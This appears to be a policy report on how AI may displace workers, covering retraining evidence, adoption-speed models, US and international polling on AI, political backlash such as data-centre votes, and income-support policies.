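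Rules against dismissing staff would not protect beginners. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated AI systems competing with 300 people for jobs at 25 firms. When AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, about 12 fewer people had jobs, 7 because of layoffs and 5 because of reduced hiring. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody but employed about 28 fewer people, because AI systems filled most of the openings and firms did not expand as much. The simulation illustrates how hiring can fall without layoffs, but its parameters are invented, so it does not predict by how much.

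The political reaction may also differ, because unsuccessful applicants rarely learn why they were turned down and so have less reason to blame AI than workers whose employers cite it when cutting their jobs. Lipson warns that early-career unemployment could deepen political disaffection among the young. The studies linking job losses to votes mostly measured factory job losses, so they offer little guidance on which party would benefit.

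### Who could adapt to losing a job

Some office workers would find a layoff much easier to manage than others. Manning and Aguirre score occupations on "adaptive capacity", meaning how well their workers could cope with losing a job and moving to another. The index combines four estimates for each occupation:

- Savings are the money workers could use quickly, after subtracting debts.
- Skill transferability is how well the workers' skills suit other occupations, with more weight on occupations that the government expects to grow.
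- Geographic density reflects how many job opportunities there are where the workers live.
- Age is the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

Occupations more exposed to AI tend to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.5. The most exposed quarter of occupations employs 37.1 million people, 26.5 million of them in occupations that score above the median. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, are in occupations with high exposure and scores in the bottom quarter. Most of these are clerical and administrative jobs.

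These figures come from the January 2026 version, the latest with a date, which covers 356 occupations. An undated abstract for Manning and Aguirre's book chapter of the same title covers 300 occupations and reports 3.3 million vulnerable workers. Both show the same overall pattern, but the size of the vulnerable group is uncertain.

A high score may predict less hardship after a job loss but not higher pay later. Manning and Aguirre cite a Danish study in which households that lost a job cut their spending by only 30 percent of the lost income and covered much of the rest from savings. Another study they cite found that severance payments worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not noticeably raise their next wage. A financial analyst who can search for six months is better off than a secretary who can't, but may still end up in a worse job than before.

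The main version of the index also counts a high share of older workers as a weakness but does not include the share under 25. Occupations with many beginners can therefore score well, although beginners are the only group with a clear employment shortfall so far.

### Which exposed workers gain from training

The most direct evidence comes from people who trained through WIOA or its predecessor. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matched trainees with similar people who had worked in occupations with similar exposure to AI but received only job-search help. Caseworkers decide who can train, so the difference between the groups does not depend only on who volunteers, but caseworkers may choose people who would have done well anyway.

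In a revised version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues report that trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 by 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and partly to more courses in skills that complement AI. The August 2025 version gave an average gain of $1,470 a quarter for 2012 to 2023.

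A gain of $2,900 a quarter is $11,600 a year, more than ten times the average effect in randomized trials and slightly more than the gains at the best sector programmes. It probably overestimates what training would do for everyone. The August 2025 study counted earnings for only three quarters after the programme and included only people who had earnings in every quarter it measured, so it left out those who trained and found no work. It also had to leave out most trainees because local agencies had not recorded their occupations.

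In the August 2025 version, the gains came largely from years when employers were short of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. If so, training would help less in a downturn caused by AI. But Card, Kluve and Weber's review found that programmes work better in recessions, so it is unclear how much training would help when many people need it at once.

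On average, exposed workers gained less from training for jobs that use a lot of AI than from leaving exposed work. In the August 2025 version, those who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than those who learned more general skills. Still, in 25 to 40 percent of occupations, workers tended to earn more when they moved into more AI-intensive jobs, so a course in using AI may help some accountants.

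Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reached a gloomier conclusion from 23 million WIOA records covering 2017 to 2023. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. They scored each person who found work by comparing the jobs before and after the programme:

I = 0.5W + 0.25C + 0.25M

- I is the person's overall score, from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), where 0 means no change.
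- W is the change in wages.
- C is the reduction in routine mental work, such as data entry.
- M is the reduction in routine manual work, such as operating a machine.

The median score was 0.01, so the typical participant's job hardly changed. About 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. Participants who did well mostly gained through higher wages rather than less routine work, and some of those gains may be recovery from an unusually bad period. Apprenticeships had the best results, but only about 5 percent of participants received any training.

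Most of the 23 million therefore got job-search help rather than training, which explains part of the contrast with Hyman and colleagues' trainees. The two studies also measure different risks. Someone who leaves data entry to write marketing copy has moved to less routine work but may be more exposed to AI. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge this and describe their study as a test of how WIOA handled earlier technologies.

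### Which earlier findings carry over

Office workers may lose a smaller share of their pay after a layoff than factory workers do. Long-serving finance workers in Pennsylvania lost far less than metalworkers, though the study included few finance workers. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree took wage cuts of 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for people who had not finished high school, and another in which more educated workers lost less. It is therefore unclear whether the percentages for factory workers are too high or too low for accountants.

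On Davis and von Wachter's figures, a worker earning $120,000 would lose $168,000 in present value after a layoff in good times and $336,000 in bad times. A training gain of $1,000 a year for 20 years would offset about 7 percent of the first loss and 4 percent of the second. The average course would therefore offset a smaller share of this worker's loss than of the loss of a worker earning $60,000.

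A longer course might restore more of the salary, but experienced workers would give up a lot of pay to take it. Suppose the worker on $120,000 could immediately find another job at $100,800, a loss of 16 percent. Two years of full-time study would cost about $200,000 in lost pay, before fees. Returning to $120,000 afterwards would add $19,200 a year, so recovering the cost would take more than ten years. The course may be worthwhile at 35 but not at 55. This calculation assumes that the new occupation would pay a beginner as much as the old one paid an expert.

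Savings and education let displaced workers search for longer, pay for courses themselves and avoid taking the first job on offer. They do not restore seniority or a good match with an employer, and losing these accounted for much of the fall in earnings in Washington State. Better-off workers are therefore likely to earn less for years after losing their jobs, as factory workers did, but fewer should fall into poverty.

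Geography should help too. A factory closure can eliminate a large share of a town's jobs, while office jobs are spread across cities with many employers, where workers can more easily find another job in the same occupation. AI layoffs may therefore cause less of the community-wide decline that explained many votes for populist parties. That decline may still matter in some college towns and state capitals in the Midwest and Mountain West, where the vulnerable clerical workers that Manning and Aguirre identify hold an unusually large share of jobs.

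A large city helps displaced workers less if many of its employers stop hiring for the same work at once. Displaced workers lose far more pay if they have to leave their occupation, as Braxton found in occupations whose software requirements had changed a lot. A steelworker could sometimes move to a factory in another industry. A paralegal's skills also suit other clerical work, but AI may reduce hiring there too. Manning and Aguirre's measure of transferable skills uses the government's employment forecasts, so it will overstate workers' options if AI shrinks several related occupations that officials expect to grow. Workers could then lose more pay after AI layoffs than after an ordinary mass layoff, because fewer of them could stay in their field.

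Choosing a new occupation is also riskier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that the best AI system solved 4.4 percent of the problems in a software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. Someone who began a two-year programming course in 2023 would have graduated into a very different market. Workers displaced by trade had more warning, since an occupation safe from Chinese imports usually stayed safe for the length of a course.

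Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, reports that some people are already leaving office jobs for work that AI can't easily do, such as teaching, health care and the trades, and that these moves involve trade-offs. Hands-on jobs vary a lot in quality. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of participants in the public system enter low-wage support jobs, such as nursing assistant, which offer little career growth. A displaced manager could become a nurse or an electrician instead, but entering these occupations takes years, and a large influx of workers could push down their pay.

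### How fast workers can adjust

An economy might absorb a given number of displaced workers over 15 years but not over five. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, built a model to test this, in which AI eventually takes over the same amount of work whether firms adopt it quickly or slowly. The number of people who lose their jobs each year is

Φ = 0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a)

- Φ is the share of the workforce displaced in a year.
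- 0.35 is the share of all work that AI eventually takes over. Levy Yeyati assumes this figure.
- κ is the speed of adoption.
- a is the share of the eventual adoption that has already happened, starting at 10 percent.

Displacement peaks when adoption is halfway complete. On the slower path (κ = 0.3), adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, and 2.6 percent of the workforce loses a job in the worst year. On the faster path (κ = 1), it takes 4.4 years, and the peak is 8.75 percent. In a workforce of 145 million, those peaks are 3.8 million and 12.7 million people a year. By comparison, about 2.5 million Americans a year were displaced for all reasons from 2023 to 2025.

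Displaced workers then need courses, advisers and job openings, and the supply of these can't grow instantly. The number who complete the move to a new job each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

- M is the share of the workforce that completes the move in a year.
- Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, which Levy Yeyati sets at 2.625 percent of the workforce in the main scenario.
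- U is the share of the workforce still trying to move.
- 1.26 is the yearly completion rate when there is no queue, taken from WIOA trainees. It implies an average of about nine and a half months.

The table applies this formula to queues of different lengths. The last column shows the average time a person would take if the queue stayed that long and nobody gave up.

| People in the queue (% of workforce) | People completing each year (% of workforce) | Average time to complete (years) |
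|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

As the wait gets longer, more people leave the workforce for early retirement or disability benefits. Pay in the jobs displaced workers are trying to enter also falls temporarily, because so many people arrive at once. In the main scenario, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the workforce for good on the slower path and 26 percent on the faster one. If the system can handle only half as many people, the figures are 24 and 45 percent.

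Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path is worth its extra costs only if AI eventually raises productivity by at least 7.2 percent, or by 12 percent if time outside work has no value. Estimates of that gain based on OECD research range from about 4 to 9 percent. The threshold depends most on how much work AI is assumed to automate. If AI eventually takes over 25 percent of work instead of 35 percent, the 7.2 percent threshold falls to 3.8 percent.

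At the peak of the slower path, each additional displaced worker costs the other people in the queue a total of about 1.3 years of average earnings, by making them wait longer or give up. Five years later, the cost is about 0.5 years. Companies have little reason to take this into account, because delaying a layoff would save other workers money but gain the employer nothing.

The model's numerical estimates are uncertain because nobody has measured how many workers an economy can absorb in a year. WIOA trained only about 37,000 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but most people find new jobs without it. The model probably underestimates the costs for white-collar workers, because Levy Yeyati bases retraining time on the short courses that WIOA pays for and leaves out the value of skills that are useful only in the old job or industry. Expanding the retraining system would help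 only modestly. If its capacity grew by 5 percent a year, the productivity gain needed to justify faster adoption would fall from 7.2 to 6.5 percent.

Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, reach a similar conclusion about speed without assuming a limit on retraining. In their model, existing firms can cut staff as soon as AI does the work more cheaply, while new products and firms take years to develop and hire people. A sudden improvement in AI immediately reduces paid hours by 4.6 percent. The same improvement spread over seven years reduces them by about a quarter of a percent, and the dip closes after about seven years.

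In the computing era, too, the losses came before the new jobs. Older firms in the industries most exposed to automation had already fallen behind in the early 1980s. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later provided 42 percent of US payroll jobs. Esposito and Zhang warn that employment statistics can exaggerate displacement for years because they record new kinds of work late. Workers and voters would also see the losses first, and an election could take place long before the new jobs arrived.

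## Public support for AI development and what moves it

In late 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. But people have several other worries about AI, and job losses have played a small part in the political campaigns against it so far. Those campaigns have mostly been about data centres and the danger that AI could escape human control.

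### American opinion

The AP-NORC Center at the University of Chicago interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent too slowly. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too quickly". About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. Only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump's main argument against slowing AI down is that China might gain an advantage, but competing with China is one of the public's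 lower priorities.

The table compares three polls on how AI would affect the number of jobs: Gallup (2026), conducted with Bentley University; CBS News (2026); and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Poll | Dates | Adults | Period in the question | Fewer jobs (%) | More jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Next 10 years | 79 | 6 |
| CBS News | 13–15 May | 2,064 | None | 65 | 18 |
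| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Next 20 years | 71 | 5 |

The answer options probably explain part of the difference. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 14 percent did. CBS's three published answers add up to 100 percent and none of them is "not sure," so some undecided people may have picked "increase."

People are more hopeful about AI's effect on economic growth than about its effect on jobs. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, describes an online poll of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, from 1 to 26 October. The share who expected AI to speed up economic growth was 10 points larger than the share who did not, while the share who expected it to create more jobs was 30 points smaller than the share who did not. Kaldor's compensation test applies to an economy that grows while some workers lose out. But expecting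 growth is not the same as expecting a good outcome. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 45 percent expected AI's overall effect on the economy to be mostly negative and 16 percent mostly positive.

Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers in Gallup's August survey worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier and up from 13 percent in 2017. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults from 3 to 24 August, and 34 percent of those aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with 19 percent of older people. Because the question concerns people's own jobs, fewer than 1,200 people answered it, but the gap between 27 percent and the 65 to 79 percent who expect fewer jobs is too large to be sampling error.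 Most Americans who expect AI to eliminate jobs do not seem to expect to lose their own.

Americans' general feelings about AI are also more negative than positive. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys that chose their respondents at random, and all five had more negative answers than positive ones. In Pew's, 52 percent said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9 percent said it made them more excited than concerned. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because such polls can be badly biased. CBS and YouGov use volunteer panels, so their figures deserve less weight than Gallup's or Pew's.

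### Whether job fears drive the opposition

Pew's figures suggest that fear for jobs is not the main reason people dislike AI, because the two have not risen together. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent, but the share more concerned than excited about AI only went from 51 to 52 percent. Concern had jumped earlier, from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT became famous and before there was much evidence of any effect on employment.

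Gallup's figures fit the job explanation better. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively*, the share expecting AI to reduce jobs within ten years rose from 73 to 79 percent in 2026, and the share saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to nearly 40 percent. The change was largest among young adults, who also face the clearest shortage of jobs in occupations exposed to AI. But two trends that move together over one year are weak evidence that one causes the other.

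CBS News reports that in a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it. Fear of job losses may create support for restrictions, or people who already dislike AI for other reasons may expect the worst of it in every respect, including jobs.

Better evidence comes from a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) gives the balance of positive over negative answers for these eight.

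| Area | Positive minus negative answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical research | +41 |
| Government services | −7 |
| Education and skills | −11 |
| Competition with China | −38 |
| Accuracy of news and information | −39 |
| Employment and jobs | −46 |
| Children's safety online | −50 |
| Personal privacy and data security | −63 |

Jobs rank third among the worries here, behind privacy and children's safety. A government that dealt convincingly with job losses would still face strong public objections to AI.

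In the same survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July, while views of AI itself hardly changed. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at 68 percent. Annenberg interviewed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July and had interviewed 1,241 of them in the earlier round, so changes in the answers mostly reflect people changing their minds. People who used AI often were much less negative about its effect on the country than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centres almost as much. Something other than general hostility to AI must therefore have turned people against data centres.

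Concern about electricity is a strong candidate for what moves public support for AI development. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 percent of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. Results like these depend heavily on the list of options, and two of the answers here concerned electricity. In a 2023 survey of Americans and Canadians, fears about jobs came ahead of every other concern about AI, including its military use. The two results are also more than two years apart, and the building of data centres became a national issue in between.

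Distrust of companies and fear of disaster are also common. In Gallup's survey, only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 76 percent thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI, up from 73 percent a year earlier. It also found that 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it, up from 69 percent. In September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned when asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" A question that names an extreme danger will draw more worried answers than an open one. But in the AP-NORC survey, which included human control and protecting workers in the same list, people attached as much importance to the first as to the second.

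Distrust may also make job fears worse. People who expect companies to share the gains from AI have less reason to fear losing a job than people who expect companies to keep everything. No survey has tested this directly.

### Other countries

Two surveys suggest that expecting AI to destroy jobs is not enough to turn a public against it. In Pew's survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job loss than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Gallup and Microsoft also surveyed 37 countries, and found that most people felt good about AI and expected it to improve their country. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones in only three countries, the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). The two surveys may not cover the same 37 countries, so the comparison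 is rough.

Worry was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that worry about AI appeared to be a Western phenomenon, though Gallup did not yet have results from France or Germany. Worry may be higher in rich countries because they have more office workers whose jobs AI could affect, or because people who are already anxious or distrustful judge a new technology more harshly. A stronger safety net does not seem to remove the worry, since the Netherlands has a much stronger one than the United States. The surveys can't show whether using AI makes people trust it or people who trust it use it more.

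### Survey experiments

A poll can show that people who fear for their jobs also want restrictions, but not that the fear causes the preference. Some political scientists have therefore run survey experiments, giving randomly assigned groups different information and comparing their answers.

Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) describes three experiments in which Zhang told some American workers about the current and future effects of automation on jobs. This convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. If the result applies to AI, people could become more aware of job losses without demanding new policies.

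Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked about AI itself. They surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023, and describe the results in Foreign Affairs' *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025). Their method had three steps:

1. Write 81 scenarios in which AI or offshoring changes prices and jobs. In one of them, AI halves the price of smartphones, eliminates a quarter of factory jobs and creates 25 percent more jobs in data science.
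2. Choose at random whether each person sees AI or offshoring scenarios, and show each person four of them.
3. Ask how strongly the person supports several government responses, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Retraining was the most popular response overall, with an average rating of about 4. But Republicans rated immigration restrictions highest, at 4.0, and trade restrictions at 3.5. Neither restriction would stop an employer from replacing staff with software. Misplaced blame can't fully explain these ratings, because the scenarios included the cause.

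The averages do not prove that AI increased Republican support for limits on immigration, because many Republicans would favour limits whatever the scenario. A separate study by Nicole Wu, which Magistro and colleagues cite, addresses this problem by telling Americans that robots threatened jobs. Republicans became more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turned against trade. Zhang, however, found no change. The experiments used different information and questions, and any effect that depends on such details is probably small.

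Public beliefs about who gains from AI may matter more than the information in any one experiment. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* uses a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians to group respondents by their beliefs about AI's effects. A significant portion believed that AI would both replace workers and harm consumers. If people thought AI would lower prices, a politician could defend it as a trade-off between consumers and workers, as free traders did with imports. That argument gives people who expect both groups to lose no reason to support AI.

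These experiments all measure what people say about an imagined or distant threat within minutes of reading about it. Someone who loses a job may react more strongly, or may blame the manager. Opinion has also moved since the surveys. Magistro and colleagues wrote that almost nobody favoured slowing AI down. By September 2026, a poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had found that most Americans wanted to slow its development, though not stop it.

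### Political action so far

A majority can dislike AI without basing their votes on it. McGuire's essay *The Coming AI Backlash*, which has the same title as the one in Foreign Affairs, notes that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest tracking poll of the issues that matter most to Americans. He predicts that it will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, but he bases this on how fast AI is improving, and no poll supports it yet. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of it. This low approval and the lack of a trusted party leave an opening for a candidate who campaigns against AI.

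More votes have been held on data centres than on any other AI issue. In 2026 Maine's legislators approved the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, according to Katrina vanden Heuvel in *The Nation*. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local data centre measures, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution as opponents' reasons, but not losing work to AI.

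These votes are weak evidence of how people would react to layoffs, but they show that AI companies depend on public permission to build data centres. Unlike new software, a data centre usually needs a permit from elected local officials. Local voters can therefore slow AI development by denying it computing power, whatever their motive. If job losses grew, data centres would be an obvious target for public anger. This is a conjecture, since no survey has tested whether people who fear for their jobs are more likely to oppose data centres.

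In Congress, the strongest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain warning signs, and would pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. If it worked, the bill would protect jobs by stopping the most capable systems from being built. But it was written to prevent a catastrophe, and it might still allow an office assistant that replaced half of an accounts department.

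On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The case is therefore also about safety. It is a poor measure of public opinion, because a few organisations can bring a lawsuit without popular support.

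Job losses may be missing from these campaigns because few have happened yet. They may also be harder to campaign on. A data centre is a specific project to oppose and a superintelligence ban is a simple demand, but workers who lose their jobs one at a time at different companies have no single decision to oppose.

### How professionals might react

No study has yet tracked how professionals vote after losing their jobs to AI. Researchers know a fair amount about how these workers differ from factory workers, but how those differences would affect politics is mostly conjecture.

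College-educated workers increasingly fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete. In Gallup's surveys, the share who worried about this rose from 8 to 20 percent between 2021 and 2023, while it stayed at 24 percent among other workers (Editor & Publisher, *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*). In 2026 it rose in both groups (Astro Awani 2026). A survey by the testing organisation ETS found that 58 percent of US workers feared becoming obsolete in the future workforce. The share was higher in the occupations closest to AI, at 74 percent in technology and 73 percent in financial services (Prenori 2026, *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era*). ETS's figures are probably so much higher than Gallup's because it asked about the future workforce in general.

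Americans with degrees are also more likely to vote than those without. *Neither Left-Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) finds that in Britain between 1997 and 2017, computers raised the pay of workers with middle and high levels of education. These workers became more likely to vote and to support the governing party because they wanted things to stay as they were. If AI began to lower their pay instead, governments could lose some of their most dependable supporters. It is unknown whether these workers would also turn out to vote in anger.

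Young people starting their careers have the clearest losses so far, but they have less political power. Young adults vote less often than older people, and those who can't find a first job have no former colleagues to organise with. They are still hostile to AI. Nearly half of people aged 18 to 29 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, and 70 percent of adults under 30 told Annenberg that they opposed a local data centre.

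Unions gave factory workers a way to act together, but few bankers, programmers or consultants belong to one. Some professions can still resist AI. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months and won contract limits on studios' use of it. Licensing rules restrict who may treat a patient or represent a client, and doctors and lawyers could use them to keep AI out. Those rules protect licence holders but would not help an office administrator. A professional backlash might therefore consist of many separate restrictions that protect the best-organised occupations and leave clerical workers exposed.

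Professionals would also find it easier to get attention. Journalists, academics and lawyers write for the public as part of their work, and journalists would be reporting on a threat to their own jobs. Publicity seems to have strengthened the reaction to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Heavy coverage of layoffs in a few visible occupations could frighten many people whose jobs were safe. It could also persuade other voters, particularly those who remember how little help factory towns received, that politicians were looking after the better off.

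Party loyalty is probably the most important difference. Americans with degrees lean Democratic, and after the trade agreement, the voters who switched parties were mainly those who already agreed with the other side on social issues. Few liberal graduates agree with Republicans on those issues, so job losses are more likely to push them to demand restrictions from Democratic politicians than to switch parties. In September, 53 percent of Democrats already called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Some of that gap may be a reaction to a Republican president who promotes AI, and it could narrow under a Democratic one.

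Professionals would have a limited effect on presidential elections because of where they live. Many of the factory workers hurt by trade and robots lived in closely divided states such as Michigan and Pennsylvania. The occupations most exposed to AI are common in large cities, which usually vote Democratic by wide margins, so the same number of angry voters would change fewer results. Professionals would have more influence in Democratic primaries, where a candidate who promised to restrict AI could win without persuading any Republicans.

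Professionals also have reasons to support AI. In Annenberg's survey, 29 percent of frequent users expected it to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month, and the difference remained after adjusting for education and income. A lawyer who works faster with AI may want better rules for it rather than less of it. That support would not disappear until job losses reached people who now benefit from AI, and by then many of them might already rely on it for their work.

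## Which policies could keep an AI transition legitimate

Better unemployment insurance for everyone who loses a job, combined with wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, would correct more of Trade Adjustment Assistance's failures than any other proposal. The two policies would still replace only part of what long-serving workers lose, and would do little for people who can't find a first job. Retraining is more popular, but it reaches few people and takes months. Policies that keep people in their jobs prevent losses that money can't fully make up for, but by slowing automation they also delay its benefits.

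### Five tests

The record of past layoffs suggests five tests for a policy.

- Reach is the share of the losers who get help. In the mid-2000s fewer than 50,000 workers a year began training under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), although Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs.
- Speed is how soon the help arrives. In 2009 the average decision on a TAA petition took 153 days.
- Income is how much of the loss the policy replaces. A long-serving worker on $60,000 loses about $84,000 in present value after a layoff in good times.
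- Jobs means whether the policy leads to work that another job seeker would not have got anyway. In a French trial of job-search help, participants gained partly at other people's expense.
- Say is the influence workers have over the change itself and over the help they receive. TAA gave them very little.

Equitable Growth draws similar principles from TAA's history. It recommends that governments match aid to the scale of the disruption, deliver it quickly and give workers more control over what they do next. No study has tested whether a policy that did all this would prevent a backlash, and the success of anti-immigration parties in Denmark and Sweden suggests that protecting workers well may not be enough.

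### Training and first jobs

Sector training has the best employment results, because it prepares people for industries that are short of staff. But it reaches few people and is slow to set up, because the best programmes turn away most applicants and take years to build relationships with employers.

Expanding training would also be expensive. Jacobs reports in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that the main federal programmes for adults and displaced workers provide about 200,000 training vouchers a year for about $500 million, or $2,500 each. The average course in randomized trials cost $13,000. Offering such a course to each of the 1.1 million long-tenured workers displaced in a typical recent year would cost about $14 billion, nearly 30 times current spending on vouchers.

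Larger vouchers alone would probably disappoint. Trainees already have to choose among about 75,000 programmes, and Equitable Growth warns that weakly regulated for-profit colleges have a long history of poor results. The retraining review that Anthropic published recommends that funders rapidly expand one leading programme for a specific group of workers and measure the results carefully.

Beginners need a different kind of help. In a paper summarised by Work Shift, Rachel Lipson distinguishes four reasons why firms might stop hiring them: young people may lack the right skills, employers may struggle to find suitable candidates, there may be too few entry-level jobs, or beginners may cost more than their work is worth to the firm. Training addresses only the first, and Lipson warns that it can't make up for a fall in entry-level hiring.

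Apprenticeships and hiring subsidies also lower the cost of employing a beginner. France more than doubled the number of apprentices to 1 million in five years by paying a large subsidy for each one and setting up industry councils. But more apprentices may not mean more jobs for young people, because some firms take the money for people they would have hired anyway. If a government pays $5,000 per apprentice and firms would have hired eight in ten of them without the subsidy, each additional job costs $25,000.

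In the United States, apprenticeships had the best results of any public training in Jacobs and Canedy's study, but they make up only about 2 percent of training under WIOA. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that both Democratic- and Republican-led states want more apprenticeships. Support from both parties matters because TAA lost its funding whenever its political supporters lost power or interest.

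### Replacing lost income

Unemployment insurance already exists in every state, so it can pay many people sooner than a new programme could. Since 1970 the Extended Benefits programme has lengthened payments when a state's unemployment is high, but the extensions can start late and unevenly. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes making them automatic and uniform across states. Studies cited in the framework found that longer benefits in the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. At an illustrative $500 a week, 13 extra weeks would cost $6,500 for each person who used them all.

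Many states still run unemployment insurance on outdated computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Most unemployed people do not claim benefits, so reaching more of them depends on simpler applications as well as longer benefits. Benefits also stop when someone finds a job, even one that pays much less than the job they lost.

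People looking for a first job usually can't claim either. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for new entrants who can't find work after a documented search, and for people who have used up their insurance. The payments would be higher for those who agree to work in understaffed fields such as health care or teaching. This is the only one of the income policies designed with new entrants in mind.

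Wage insurance keeps paying people after they find work, making up part of the drop in their pay. The version in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) got older workers back to work sooner and paid for itself, but it excluded people under 50 and anyone earning more than $50,000 in the new job. A version for all displaced workers that covered half of their lost pay for two years would replace about 11 percent of the total earnings a worker loses after a layoff in a strong economy, whether they had earned $60,000 or $120,000. Covering five years would replace about a quarter.

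If all 1.1 million long-tenured displaced workers received the average TAA payment of about $5,600, wage insurance would cost about $6 billion a year before any savings. Many would not qualify because they find jobs that pay as much as before, but removing the old limits on age and earnings would raise the average payment. The savings also might not hold at that scale, since employers could respond by offering lower pay.

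### Keeping people in work

US law requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Earlier notice could help, because long spells without work tend to lower people's next wage.

Sixty days' notice is much shorter than the 49 weeks that TAA participants spent on average in education and training. Equitable Growth wants incentives for firms to warn workers much earlier and suggests that a layoff notice could automatically make people eligible for help. The notice rule would still not cover an employer that uses AI to cut a few jobs at a time.

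Notice is most useful if the employer has another job to offer. Anthropic proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move staff into substantially different roles. The credits would give companies a reason to use what they already know about their workers, and workers would keep their seniority, which retraining can't restore. But governments would struggle to tell a new role from an old one with a new title, and Anthropic cites widespread fraud in a pandemic programme as a warning.

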